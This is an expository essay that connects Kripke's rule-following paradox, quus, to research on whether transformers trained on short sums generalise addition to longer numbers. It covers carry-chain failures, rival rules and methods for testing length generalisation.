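# Whether neural networks learn addition or a different rule that fails on longer numbers

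## Addition, quus and networks trained on short sums

A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Researchers often use addition as a test case because they can generate as many sums as they like and check every answer. Trained networks usually get all or nearly all sums right when the numbers are no longer than those in their examples. Some networks also add longer numbers correctly, but many go wrong when the numbers are only slightly longer.

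When a network fails on longer sums, its answers to short sums fit addition, but its answers to short and long sums taken together fit some other function. It is then unclear which of the two functions the network has learned, and what would make either answer correct. Philosophers were arguing about the same question in relation to people long before anyone trained such networks. Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and his main example was also addition.

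### Adding in columns

To add 68 and 57 by the school method, a pupil writes one number under the other, aligning units and tens, and works from the right. In the units column, 8 + 7 = 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. In the tens column, 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 1. No columns remain, so the pupil writes the carried 1 in front, which gives 125.

Each step of column addition takes two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, and gives a digit to write and a carry to pass on. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. The method is a table with 200 entries, plus the instruction to line the numbers up and repeat until the digits run out. It doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, so someone who has the table and the instruction can add a pair of 1,000-digit numbers.

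Carries are the hard part of addition because they make a digit of the answer depend on columns other than its own. Even the leftmost digit can depend on the rightmost column. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. In the second sum, the units column produces a carry, and the digits in every other column sum to nine, so each column passes the carry to the next in what is called a carry chain. Two random digits sum to nine only one time in ten, so long chains are rare among random sums.

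### Training a network to add

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set-up. Its basic network reads and produces text in units called tokens, and each token is one of thirteen characters: the ten digits, the plus sign, the equals sign and a line break. A training example is a line like 128+367=495. Given the characters so far, the network assigns each of the thirteen a probability of coming next. Its 10.6 million weights start out random, and training adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct next character. Nobody programs in a rule for carrying. To get an answer from the trained network, a user enters "128+367=", takes a likely next character, appends it and runs the network again, which produces the answer one digit at a time.

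Writing the answer in the usual order is awkward for a network, because it has to produce the leftmost digit first, and that digit may depend on all the others. Lee and colleagues found that networks learn addition from far fewer examples when the answer is written backwards, as 594 instead of 495.

The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and repeatedly updates each list by attending to the other tokens. These updates carry little information about order, so most transformers also have a positional encoding, which gives each token's place in the sequence. Lee and colleagues used an absolute encoding, in which each place has its own code. Addition depends heavily on position, since a 5 may be worth five or five million depending on where it is. Long sums also contain places that never occurred in training,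 so training could not have adjusted the network to them. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, attribute much of transformers' poor arithmetic to trouble tracking each digit's exact position.

The training range is the set of operand lengths in the training data. In the best-known experiments of McLeish and colleagues, it runs from 1 to 20 digits, with 20 million sample sums. There are about 10^40 pairs of numbers of at most 20 digits, so the samples cover a tiny fraction of them, and a network that does well on new sums within the range cannot be recalling memorised answers. Lee and colleagues place what their networks learned somewhere between memorisation and addition, as "a mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths". Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training range.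 McLeish and colleagues achieved this with up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on at most 20 digits.

Percentages like that one are exact match, the share of test problems on which every digit of the answer is right. Some researchers report a more lenient measure, token accuracy, which is the share of individual digits the network gets right when it is given the correct digits before them. Token accuracy can be much higher than exact match. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, gets a whole 21-digit answer right only about 81% of the time. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports 100% token accuracy for six network designs on sums of one to eight digits, and lower accuracy beyond eight. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) counts an answer as right only if the complete output is right,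 including the end marker.

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, so the training data included each of the 200 steps of the column method. On average, the network got 92% of these two-digit sums exactly right. When Shintani put a zero in front of the same numbers, writing 049+007 instead of 49+07, that figure fell to 0.08%. On real three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, it was 0.02%. A leading zero changes nothing in column addition, so the network is unlikely to have learned column steps that it could apply at any position. A network this small, which made errors even on its training sums, is weak evidence about larger ones, but the experiment does rule out the explanation that networks fail on longer sums because their training examples lacked some step of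 the method.

### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's quus

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who is learning to write out number series on command. As Ginsborg retells it in *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020), the pupil handles "+2" competently up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil does not see the problem. In one version of the exchange that Ginsborg quotes, he points to the series and replies, "But I went on in the same way!" The teacher cannot refute him using what he wrote up to 1000, because it fits "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 from there on" equally well.

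Kripke's version concerns a person who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 just keeps the example small.) She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition, which in words comes to this:

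- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she ever gave was also correct for quus. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 sum to 125, but he claims that she never used "+" to mean addition. Kripke grants that this claim is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic wants to know which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic lets her have a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her own mind and behaviour. If she still cannot produce the fact, he concludes that there isn't one.

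Quus is contrived, but similar functions can be constructed for any finite set of sums. Let N be larger than every operand in the set. For each whole number k from 1 upwards, define a function that equals x + y when x and y are both below N, and x + y + k otherwise. These infinitely many functions all agree with addition on every sum in the set, but differ from addition and from one another whenever either operand is N or larger. Adding more sums to the set may require a larger N, but infinitely many such functions will still fit.

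One might suspect the word "otherwise", as if a deviant function always needed a switch that flips at some arbitrary point. It doesn't. Consider

x + y + x(x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − 56).

For any whole number x from 0 to 56, one of the factors is zero, so the product is zero and only ordinary addition remains. At x = 57 the product is 57 × 56 × … × 1, a 77-digit number. A philosophy teacher's blog post, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, gives a similar but more everyday example, in which a child continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111 because she is listing the roots of (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0.

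The same argument applies to a network trained on numbers of up to n digits, with N = 10^n. Any rule that agrees with addition below N but differs from it somewhere above fits the training data exactly as well as addition does. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) built such a rival in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small networks to add by moving over a grid and reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data recorded every step of the schoolbook method for operands of at most three digits. For binary numbers, they constructed a machine that reproduces every one of these records but stops too early on longer sums. Showing the working along with the answers therefore doesn't rule out such a rival, even if the data include every sum with operands of up to three digits. The rival is not much more complicated than the machine that adds, since it needs 14 internal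 states compared with 11.

A 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold, which Papazov and colleagues cite, goes further. It shows that no single learning procedure can eventually identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, even with an endless supply of them. The theorem may not apply to a learner that only has to consider a narrower range of functions.

Several of the networks that Papazov and colleagues trained added correctly up to 5,000 digits, where the testing stopped, although their data fitted a rule like quus equally well. The existence of such rival rules therefore doesn't imply that networks usually learn one. When a network does learn addition from such data, something in the architecture, the data format or the training procedure must have favoured addition over the other rules that fit. Researchers call this an inductive bias.

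### Function, algorithm and rule

Asking which rule a network has learned can mean several things. One is asking which function it computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. A function in this sense is a list of inputs paired with outputs, infinite in the case of addition, and it doesn't specify a method for finding the outputs.

An algorithm is a procedure for computing a function's outputs, and the same function can be computed by different algorithms. To add 68 and 57, one child might work in columns, while another adds 60 and 50, then 8 and 7, then the two results. The blog post on rule-following cites work on modular addition (addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2) in which networks of similar design learned several different algorithms. A network could therefore compute sums perfectly without doing anything that resembles carrying.

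Wittgenstein and Kripke were interested in a rule as the standard that makes an output count as a mistake. If someone forgets to carry from the units column and answers 115 to 68 + 57, we conclude that she was following addition and slipped, not that she was following a peculiar rule on which 115 is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "correct". It is arithmetically correct that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone means by their words. Whether "125" is the correct reply to "68 + 57 = ?" also depends on what the speaker means by "+", and someone who meant quus would be making a mistake if she answered "125".

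Shintani's network gets 92% of two-digit sums right, so strictly speaking the function it computes is not addition, even for two-digit numbers. We can describe it as following addition and making a mistake on about one sum in twelve, or as following a patchier rule without mistakes, and the outputs are the same either way. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a model with 95% accuracy has failed to understand addition altogether, because a child who understands addition does not occasionally make 2 + 2 equal 5. That inference seems hasty, since people who understand addition do drop carries, especially in long sums, and still count as adding. A pattern in the errors would be evidence that they are not mere slips, for instance if they all occurred in sums of twenty-one digits or more, but an accuracy figure alone does not reveal a pattern.

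A trained network is in one respect easier to study than the person in Kripke's story. The sceptic starts from her past sums, which are a finite and fixed record. With a network, we have the weights as well as the past answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on a sum that never occurred in training, such as 68 + 57, and see its answer instead of guessing from earlier ones. Experiments can therefore partly settle which function the network computes, but they can test only finitely many of the infinitely many possible inputs. Papazov and colleagues prove that, for the kind of machines they study, no general procedure can take two machines and determine how long the test inputs must be before agreement on the tests guarantees agreement on all inputs. Researchers can also investigate the network's algorithm, because they can inspect every weight and intermediate result.

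It is much less clear that any experiment would help identify the rule. Even a complete table of a network's outputs, for numbers of every length, would not show whether its answer to 68 + 57 was a mistake under the network's rule. Kripke argued that a person's rule is not simply whatever she is disposed to answer, and his argument may also count against defining a network's rule by its outputs. The person in his story could also be given new sums, for as long as she was alive and willing, but this did not persuade his sceptic.

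## Rules that agree with addition up to a length, and the errors that reveal them

Kripke chose quus because it was easy to state, and nothing about short sums would lead a network to answer 5. A network is more likely to learn a rival rule that it could reach just by missing a part of addition that short sums never require. Each of these rules produces its own kind of wrong answer, so a network's errors on longer sums are evidence of which rule it has learned.

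### Four rules that get every three-digit sum right

Suppose the training range is one to three digits. It contains a million sums, from 0 + 0 to 999 + 999, and each of the four rules described here agrees with addition on all of them.

The last-three-digits rule adds only the last three digits of each number. It gives (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000), where "a mod 1000" means the remainder when a is divided by 1000. For 4512 + 2346 it gives 512 + 346 = 858, but the correct sum is 6858. Whenever either operand has more than three digits, the rule's answer is too small by a whole number of thousands.

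The short-carry rule adds every column, however long the numbers are, but it works out the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right, assuming that no carry entered those three. It adds 4512 + 2346 correctly. In 9999 + 1, the units column produces a carry that has to pass through the tens, hundreds and thousands to reach the fifth column. Those three columns each sum to nine and produce no carry by themselves, so the rule gives 0000 instead of 10000. For 99999 + 1, it gives 90000 instead of 100000. The rule fails only when a carry passes through at least three columns that sum to nine, and each carry lost in this way leaves the answer too small by a power of ten.

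The four-digit-answer rule adds correctly but stops after four digits, because the longest answer in the training range, 999 + 999 = 1998, has four. It also gets 4512 + 2346 = 6858 right, since that answer has four digits too. But 4512 + 7346 is 11858, and the rule gives 1185 if the network writes the leftmost digit first, or 1858 if it writes the units first. The digits it writes are correct, and the missing ones are all at one end.

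The last rule is a stored table, which lists the million sums and has no answer for any other. No network can follow this rule strictly, because a network always produces some output by assigning probabilities to the next character, whatever the input. If a network had stored such a table, the table would not determine its output for 4512 + 2346. A complete table is not feasible for a training range of 20 digits, which has about 10^40 possible sums.

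| Rule | 4512 + 2346 | 4512 + 7346 | 9999 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6858 | 11858 | 10000 |
| Last three digits | 858 | 858 | 1000 |
| Short carry | 6858 | 11858 | 0000 |
| Four-digit answer, leftmost digit first | 6858 | 1185 | 1000 |
| Four-digit answer, units first | 6858 | 1858 | 0000 |
| Stored table | none | none | none |

A single error may fit more than one rule. An answer of 1000 to 9999 + 1 could come from reading only the last three digits of each operand or from stopping after four digits of the answer. A sum like 4512 + 7346 distinguishes the two, because the first rule gives 858 and the second gives 1185.

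Some of these rules can also be detected without knowing the right answer. Addition is associative, meaning that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z). The last-three-digits rule is not associative. It gives 5 for (999 + 1) + 5, because it reads 1000 as 0, but 1005 for 999 + (1 + 5). In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) argue that structure of this kind lets a learner go from a few digits to any number. If increasing one operand by some amount always increases the answer by the same amount, then a finite set of examples that shows every possible carry determines all the other sums. They mention Kripke's sceptic in a footnote, and claim only that mathematical axioms make this assumption explicit. Associativity alone would not be enough, since a rule that adds and then replaces any result above 1998 with 1998 is associative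 and gets every sum of two three-digit numbers right. The stronger assumption excludes that rule, but only because it already covers numbers of every length.

### Which of these errors trained networks make

*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for a last-digits rule. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers with an absolute positional encoding on 100,000 random sums in which the longer operand had exactly four digits (or, in other runs, five), and padded the numbers with leading zeros. In the four-digit data, the fifth column of the operands always holds a zero, and the fifth digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, because only a carry can reach it. No example shows what a 7 in that column would contribute. Xu and colleagues conclude that a network trained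 on n digits learns (a mod 10^n) + (b mod 10^n), which for n = 3 is the last-three-digits rule.

The claim that networks ignore digits in columns beyond their training length is presented as a theorem with an informal proof, but the proof seems to establish less. It shows that training gives the network no information about non-zero digits in those columns. Without that information, the network need not ignore such digits and might respond to them in any way. The experiments are more convincing. On longer sums, the networks almost always got the lowest four or five digits of the answer right, while accuracy on the seventh, eighth and ninth digits stayed near zero. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* describes the failure of networks beyond their training length as a fall to "random guessing", which does not fit these results, because random guessing would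 get about one digit in ten right in every column.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks to give the remainder of a + b on division by some number p, again with four-digit operands. If such a network ignores everything beyond the fourth digit, one can calculate how often it will be right on longer operands. The ignored part is always a multiple of 10,000. When p = 150, successive multiples of 10,000 leave remainders of 100, 50 and 0, and then the pattern repeats, so the network should be right one time in three. Its accuracy on operands of five to nine digits was between 32.3% and 33.7%. For p = 201, the calculation predicts no right answers at five or six digits and about 0.5% from seven digits on, and the results for five to nine digits were 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.5%. For p = 50, the ignored digits should never matter, but accuracy still fell to between 91% and 95% at six digits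 and beyond, so the extra digits had some effect.

Padding numbers with zeros keeps each column in the same place. Without it, a longer number pushes digits into positions that had a different role in training or never occurred, and the network may match up the wrong columns. If it shifted the second operand of 4512 + 346 one place to the left, it would compute 4512 + 3460 and answer 7972. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained on three digits failed "dramatically" on six-digit sums until the training inputs were padded. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reports that an older type of network learned addition most often when one operand was placed under the other, less often when the operands were side by side with padding, and least often without padding. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that large language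 models also misalign columns.

Price and colleagues also found networks that behaved much like the short-carry rule. Their Neural GPU updates every position from its neighbours and repeats this more times for longer inputs. After training on 20-digit numbers, it got more than 99% of much longer random sums right, but it failed on long carry chains. To see how regular this was, they trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The chain length at which a network began to fail more than half the time was between seven and nine columns for 94% of the networks, and at least 33 for 5.5%. The best network handled chains of up to 112 columns.

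The limit of seven to nine columns probably comes from the training data. Only about one random carry in ten million has to travel seven columns, so training did almost nothing to teach the networks to handle longer chains. When Price and colleagues added sums with long carry chains to the training data, the limit rose with the longest chains in training. The networks then usually got chains of 20 right, the longest that 20-digit operands allow, but not chains of 30.

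Transformers may acquire a similar limit. Xu and colleagues argue that transformers whose positional encoding gives only the distances between tokens will lose a carry that has to pass through n − 1 or more columns summing to nine. They did not test this on long chains, but cite overall accuracy measured by other researchers. A network can also fail on long chains even on numbers of the length it was trained on. The small transformers in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) did so until the researchers added more such chains to the training data, after which most of them got more than 99.999% of 5- to 15-digit problems right. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reported that a network learned to handle columns summing to nine much more erratically than other cases.

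*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that almost all of a network's errors on 20-digit sums occurred where there were at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring columns. But a random 20-digit sum has about ten carries, so nearly all such sums meet both conditions, including those the network gets right. Unless the researchers balanced their test sums, this is little evidence that carries caused the errors. The paper also reports that wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly among the two leftmost. This is more informative because it shows that the network still handled most columns correctly.

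Answers that end too early have a different cause. Networks usually end an answer by producing a special end marker, and they learn when to produce it during training. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, using a task where a network translates commands such as "walk left twice" into a sequence of actions. Transformers trained on outputs of up to 22 actions got none of the longer ones exactly right. When the researchers blocked the end marker and cut the output at the right length, 53% were exactly right. With training outputs of up to 40 actions, the same change raised exact match from 0% to 97%, so almost all the errors in that case came from stopping at the wrong point.

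For recurrent networks, which read the input one token at a time, blocking the end marker in the 22-action experiment raised exact match only from 16% to 18%. These networks tended to repeat the last action or produce unrelated ones when forced to continue past the trained length. But when Newman and colleagues trained them without any end marker, they got 61% right. Learning when to stop had apparently interfered with learning what to write, so a network that stops too early may not have learned how to continue. A more recent example of stopping at the trained length appears in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), where a network trained on four-letter sequences received five letters and returned four.

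For addition, the evidence for early stopping is less direct. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained networks on their own answers to progressively longer sums, and noticed that many of the wrong answers were too short. Removing the short answers, without checking whether the rest were correct, kept accuracy above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits, while networks trained on all their own answers got steadily worse. Errors that shorten the answer must therefore have caused much of the decline, but they may not be errors of stopping early. The four-digit-answer rule leaves a correct answer with one end missing, but a network that drops a digit in the middle also gives a short answer.

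In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced training data with a rule that only sometimes agrees with addition. Their network first learned sums of three to seven digits. To make longer examples, they split the operands into blocks, had the network add each pair of blocks, and joined the results. The result is wrong if a carry crosses from one block to the next: 1160 + 2245 becomes 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. Networks trained on these faulty sums improved at first and then got worse. Shin and colleagues then removed every sum with a carry between blocks, so the remaining long sums fitted both addition and the joining rule. The network learned to add correctly even when a carry crossed between blocks. It had still seen many carries inside blocks, and may have applied what it learned from them to other positions.

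The same method gave high accuracy overall on another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. But when two strings were joined to make a training example, the training answer was never longer than the longest run in either string. Accuracy was close to zero on strings where the run across the join was three symbols longer than that maximum. The network could apply a familiar step in a new place, but it could not produce a kind of answer that was absent from its training.

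### One network failing in four stages

Shintani studied one kind of failure in more detail, starting with the very small network that failed on its own two-digit training sums once they had a leading zero. Shintani then added training examples to repair one fault at a time and examined what still went wrong. The tests used three kinds of three-digit sums with no leading zeros: sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, sums with such a carry, such as 289 + 173, and sums with a carry into the thousands, such as 782 + 289. Each experiment used 1,000 sums of each kind per random seed, with five seeds in most experiments and ten in the last.

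The first fault concerned layout. Training on the same 10,000 sums in both formats, 49+07 and 049+007, raised exact match on the longer format from 0.08% to 44%. That is still low for sums the network had trained on. Its accuracy on the two-digit format also fell, from 92% to 59%. Several other ways of encoding position, tried without training examples in the longer format, left exact match on that format below 0.1%. Even the network trained on both formats still had zero exact match on real three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds.

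The second fault was in the hundreds digit. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it does not. The network kept following this pattern on longer numbers, so for 289 + 173 it would write 1 in the hundreds place instead of 4. The last-digits rule for a two-digit range would also give 1 there, since 89 + 73 = 162.

Shintani measured this with the scores the network gives each possible digit before converting them into probabilities. On one set of test sums, the digit that signals a carry scored an average of 288 points more than the correct digit. After training on examples aimed at this confusion, it scored 110 points less. The same amount of extra training on duplicates of the old examples made no such difference, so the content of the new examples mattered, not just the extra training. But exact match rose only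 to between 2.5% and 4.5%. The network now got the top two digits right in 31% to 69% of sums, depending on the kind of sum, but in those cases it got both lower digits right only 5% to 8% of the time.

The third fault was that the network could not combine correct upper digits with correct lower ones. Shintani took a network whose carrying had been repaired and compared four sets of extra training examples, all the same size. Examples that taught only the upper digits helped little more than a control set. Those that taught only the lower digits helped somewhat, and those that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most. The order was the same in a larger network with two layers.

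In that larger network, the fourth fault was almost entirely in the tens digit. Among wrong answers whose top two digits were right, 95% to 97% had only the tens digit wrong. On average, that digit was too low when the tens column should not produce a carry and too high when it should. Examples aimed at this error raised exact-match accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66% to 82%, and did better than the control in nine of ten pairs of runs.

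| Network and training data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, two-digit sums in both layouts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| One layer, with examples for the hundreds digit | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| One layer, carries repaired, lower digits taught with upper ones | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| Two layers, same comparison | 73.3% | 75.3% | 71.6% |
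| Two layers, with examples for the tens error | 79.7% | 85.5% | 82.2% |

Only the first two faults are evidence of what a network does after training on numbers below 100. By the later stages, the network had received examples aimed at the sums it was getting wrong, so the order of the faults may partly reflect the order of the repairs. Shintani also relied on outputs, scores and attention patterns, and did not trace the carry signal through the weights. The experiments do show that a single accuracy figure for longer sums can combine several faults, and that removing one of them may hardly change the figure.

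### When errors amount to a rule

If a network always chooses the most probable next character, a list of inputs and outputs can describe its answers to longer sums, whatever they are. A useful rule also predicts answers that were not used to find it, including the wrong ones. Suppose a network trained on three-digit numbers answers 858 to 4512 + 2346. If it is adding only the last three digits of each number, it will answer 1111 to 7208 + 1903 instead of the correct 9111. One such answer would be strong evidence for the rule, because few other faults would produce it, and a few dozen would leave little doubt.

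Xu and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard, because their rule predicted accuracy on tasks with different values of p, often to within a percentage point. The carry signal that Shintani found meets it for one digit of the answer but not for the others. The later error in the tens is only a tendency, because the digit is likely to be too low but we can't predict from that which digit the network will write.

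Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed can help show where an error comes from. When Price and colleagues trained the Neural GPU to multiply, it sometimes failed on one-digit numbers with long rows of zeros in front, and networks with different seeds failed on different examples. But they all failed on long carries, which suggests that something in the design or the training data causes that error. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, five networks with different seeds got an average of 31% right when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers. When at least four of the five agreed on an answer, it was right 93% of the time. If all five had learned the same wrong rule, they would often have agreed on wrong answers, but they seldom did, though each may still have been following its own rule.

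Errors can also change as training continues. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers*, a network trained on three-digit sums got about 20% of six-digit sums right after 500 passes through its training data, but only 2% after 1,000. The researchers saw this with other settings and starting weights too, and could not explain it. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that networks reach near-perfect accuracy within the training range early on, while their handling of longer sums continues to vary. At any one point in training, such a network's wrong answers may still follow a pattern. But if those answers change while its answers to short sums stay the same, the examples and the training method do not determine a particular rule for longer sums. And if no simple rule predicts the wrong answers at any stage, it is more accurate to say that the network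 has learned to add numbers up to a certain length than that it has learned a different rule.

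## Testing a network on longer sums

The simplest way to test whether a network has learned addition is to give it longer sums than those it was trained on. The result depends heavily on how testers choose the lengths, draw the numbers and score the answers. If the test leaves out rare kinds of sum, a network using a rule other than addition can get a nearly perfect score.

### Choosing the lengths

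Testers first need to know the training range, which includes both the longest operand and how common each length was. If the training numbers were drawn uniformly from 0 to 10^20 − 1, 90% of them had exactly 20 digits and practically none had fewer than ten. If the trainers picked a length at random before picking the digits, every length from 1 to 20 was equally common. Testers also need to know whether the two operands always had the same length and whether they were padded with zeros. If a language model learned from web text before it was trained on sums, nobody knows its full training range, because the text may contain long sums.

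The next step is to test the network on new sums within the training range. If it can't do short sums, its failures on long ones mean little. But a high score on new short sums is weak evidence that the network will extend the rule. Shintani showed this with a simple program that stores every column step in the training sums and uses the stored steps to answer other sums. When Shintani set aside a random fifth of all two-digit sums, the program answered all of them, because the remaining four fifths contained every step it needed. It answered none when Shintani instead set aside all the sums with certain pairs of units digits, or those that needed a sustained carry.

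Testers need sums both slightly longer and much longer than those in training. Lengths just past the training maximum n, such as n + 1 and n + 2, show where failures begin. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports that a standard transformer trained on numbers of up to 40 digits got 0% of 100-digit sums right. That score alone doesn't show whether the network broke down at 41 digits or at 90, which would suggest different faults. Lengths several times n matter because some faults appear only in longer sums. For example, a test on 24-digit numbers can't detect that a network loses a carry after 30 columns.

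It is best to score each length separately, because an average over several lengths can hide a steep fall in accuracy. An average of 50% over two lengths might mean that the network gets half the sums right at each length, or all of them at one and none at the other. Shin and colleagues plotted accuracy by operand length, up to 23 digits, which shows where accuracy falls.

Another check is to write short sums in the layout of long ones, with leading zeros. Shintani's smallest network failed this almost completely. When a network fails, its wrong answers on longer sums may come from misreading the layout, so they are poor evidence about how it carries.

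### How many sums to test

Testers usually fix the length of both operands and pick their digits at random. Suppose a network gets 2,000 such sums right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 2,000 right answers in a row would be (1 − p)^2000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0015. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network fails on no more than about 0.15% of sums drawn this way. When the number of trials is large and the network makes no errors, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The limit is 3% for 100 trials and 26% for ten.

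This calculation assumes that each sum is an independent trial. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave a language model ten problems per prompt and found that answers within a prompt tended to be right or wrong together. They widened their error bars to allow for this, because 100 problems in ten prompts provide less information than 100 problems in 100 prompts.

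More importantly, the limit applies only to sums drawn in the same way. For example, the short-carry rule, which looks back three columns, fails when one column produces a carry and the next three all pass it on. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more, which produces a carry, and 10 sum to nine, which passes one on. The chance that a given column starts a failure is 0.45 × 0.1³, or 0.00045. In a 20-digit sum, 17 columns have at least three more to their left, so the rule fails on about 17 × 0.00045, or 0.8%, of random sums.

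A test with 2,000 random sums would expose this rule, which should get about 15 of them wrong. But a rule that looks back five columns fails on only about 0.007% of random 20-digit sums, so the same test would usually find no failures. Each extra column of look-back makes failures about ten times rarer, so testers would need about ten times as many random sums to find one, which soon becomes impractical.

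### Scoring whole answers

Exact match counts an answer as wrong even if 20 of its 21 digits are right. Accuracy per digit, by contrast, hides the failures that distinguish rival rules from addition. When the short-carry rule fails on a random sum, it usually gets only one digit wrong, so its accuracy per digit is about 99.96% on 20-digit sums and still about 99.95% on 200-digit sums, where its exact match has fallen to 92%.

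Padding can inflate the figure further. If a network fills 25 positions for every answer and the correct answer has seven digits, it can score 72% just by writing the 18 leading zeros. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) avoid scoring padded positions for this reason in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*.

Another fault of token accuracy is that the network never has to build on its own output. Two of the positional encodings that Shintani tried raised token accuracy on short sums in the longer layout from 20% to 33% and 36%, but the network got no answers exactly right with either one.

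Accuracy in each column still helps show where the wrong digits are, but it can't replace exact match as the measure of success.

Testers should also decide in advance how to score replies that contain no readable number. Barman and colleagues counted them as wrong. Hou and colleagues left out prompts whose replies they could not read at all, which were 0% to 9% of the total and mostly long problems. Leaving these out could make a model look more accurate on long problems, where it is weakest, but in this case counting them as wrong moved the estimated point of collapse by at most 5%.

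### Slips and cliffs

Even a network that has learned to add may make occasional slips. If it gets each digit wrong independently 0.1% of the time, it gets 0.999^20, or 98%, of 20-digit answers right, and 0.999^200, or 82%, of 200-digit answers. Slips like these make accuracy decline slowly, so they can't explain why a network would be nearly perfect at 20 digits and get nothing right at 22.

Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule to apply it to longer numbers, or at least to lose accuracy gradually as the numbers strain its memory or precision. They interpret a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that the system learned something tied to the training lengths.

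A slow decline isn't proof of addition, however, because rival rules can produce one too:

| Source of error | Wrong on random 20-digit sums | Wrong on random 200-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, 0.1% per digit | 2% | 18% |
| Carry rule that looks back three columns | 0.8% | 8% |
| Carry rule that looks back five columns | 0.007% | 0.09% |
| Carry rule that looks back seven columns | 0.00006% | 0.0009% |

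On random sums, the short-carry rule gets fewer than one digit in 2,000 wrong, so its results look like correct addition with occasional random errors. But it fails on every sum in which a carry has to pass through three or more columns, whereas random errors would be spread over all kinds of sum.

A sudden drop in accuracy does not always show where the training range ended, either. Hou and colleagues gave language models from 2025, without access to a calculator or code, tasks that repeat one operation many times, including addition. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed close to perfect and then collapsed faster than it would if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. The collapse came at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps. The researchers leave the cause open. The models may have made more errors per digit on longer problems, which would produce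 a sudden drop without any change of rule.

Training the same kind of network several times with different values of n can separate these explanations. If the length at which accuracy drops sharply changes with n, the training range is responsible. If that length stays the same, the cause is more likely a limit on how much the network can process.

### Repeating the training with different seeds

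A test of one network may be weak evidence about the design or the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them at 40 digits. The networks wrote their answers backwards and had extra markers to show which digits belonged in the same column. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters, one with high scores and one with low scores, although the networks in both had the same design and the same kind of training.

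Exact match could create such clusters artificially, because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, the lowest probability each network gave to any digit of the correct answer, and still found two clusters.

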